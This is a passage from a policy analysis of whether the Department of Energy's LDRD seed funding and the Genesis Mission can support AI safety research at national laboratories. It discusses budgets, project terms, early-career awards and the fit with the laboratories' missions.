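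An AI safety researcher might still find a place in some of these projects. Lawrence Berkeley leads one that will let AI run particle accelerators with little human help, and someone has to decide which settings the AI may change unsupervised and how operators will notice when it is wrong. But the researcher would be working on part of someone else's project, and competition is stiff. The Department chose 278 of more than 5,000 proposals in the first round. National laboratories lead 87 of the chosen projects.

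Genesis's future funding is uncertain. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the new office that runs it, but the House energy and water bill gave that office nothing, while giving the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the administration had requested. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told Congress total federal research funding is also set to fall in 2027. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the companies' contributions, which are tools and credits and do not pay salaries.

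Some money does go to AI safety. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists tests of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or attack the power grid, as well as facilities where developers can safely test new systems, but gives no budget for any of this. The Department's cybersecurity office also has a programme called AI-FORTS (Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems). The House Science Committee mentions it without a funding figure, and the name could cover both securing AI and using AI to secure the grid.

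Early-career awards are another possible route. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Department announced $96 million for early-career researchers in October. Its existing early-career programme funds five years of research, longer than LDRD does. Of the Los Alamos staff who have won its awards since 2015, 94 percent had already led an LDRD project. Strong researchers win both kinds of funding, so LDRD may not have caused their later success, but a junior scientist clearly can move from one to the other. The research has to fit an Office of Science programme, so the award suits work on the mathematics of uncertainty better than work on the misuse of chatbots.

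### Is LDRD a good vehicle for AI safety work?

The best argument for LDRD is that a laboratory can start work on a problem before anyone in Washington has agreed that it exists. Sandia was planning research on trust in AI in 2020, well before most of the public had used a chatbot. A sponsored programme would have needed a willing sponsor, a budget request and an act of Congress. LDRD's yearly competition reduces that lead somewhat, but the laboratories' quicker routes avoid much of the delay.

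Seed money is likely to follow sponsors' priorities even though sponsors do not choose the projects, which weakens the argument that it frees researchers from those priorities. Reviewers favour ideas that could grow into large programmes, so they have to guess what sponsors will want in three years. With billions of dollars going to AI for science, a reviewer thinking about later funding has a good reason to prefer a model that designs alloys to a study of whether people should trust that model.

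A laboratory could resist this by reserving some LDRD money for research that has no likely sponsor. That would make good use of LDRD's independence, but more of the projects would end with nobody to continue them. The laboratory would have to accept published methods and trained people as the results.

Budgets limit only some kinds of research. An average project's budget is far too small to train a large model. The technology companies' contributions to Genesis alone are worth more than twice what all 17 laboratories spend on LDRD in a year. But testing an existing model costs much less than training one. The laboratories at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne also had the three fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list in November 2025. A project that gets time on one of them can do more than its budget suggests, but it has to compete for that time with physicists and weapons designers.

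The short project terms are a bigger problem. Three years is long enough to invent a test and show that it works on current models, but too short to keep testing as new models come out or to learn whether people's trust in a tool changes over five years of daily use. LDRD makes sense for that longer work only if a sponsor is likely to take over, and so far no sponsor clearly has.

The focus on the laboratories' own missions helps some kinds of AI safety research and hinders others. A weapons laboratory can study how AI fails on secret data, with operators whose mistakes would be very serious, which few universities or companies can do. It also has the experts to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear or biological weapons would work. Research on how AI affects ordinary users, or on controlling very capable general systems, is harder to fit into those missions. A government that wanted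 such research at the laboratories would do better to pay for it directly than to wait for laboratory directors to choose it.
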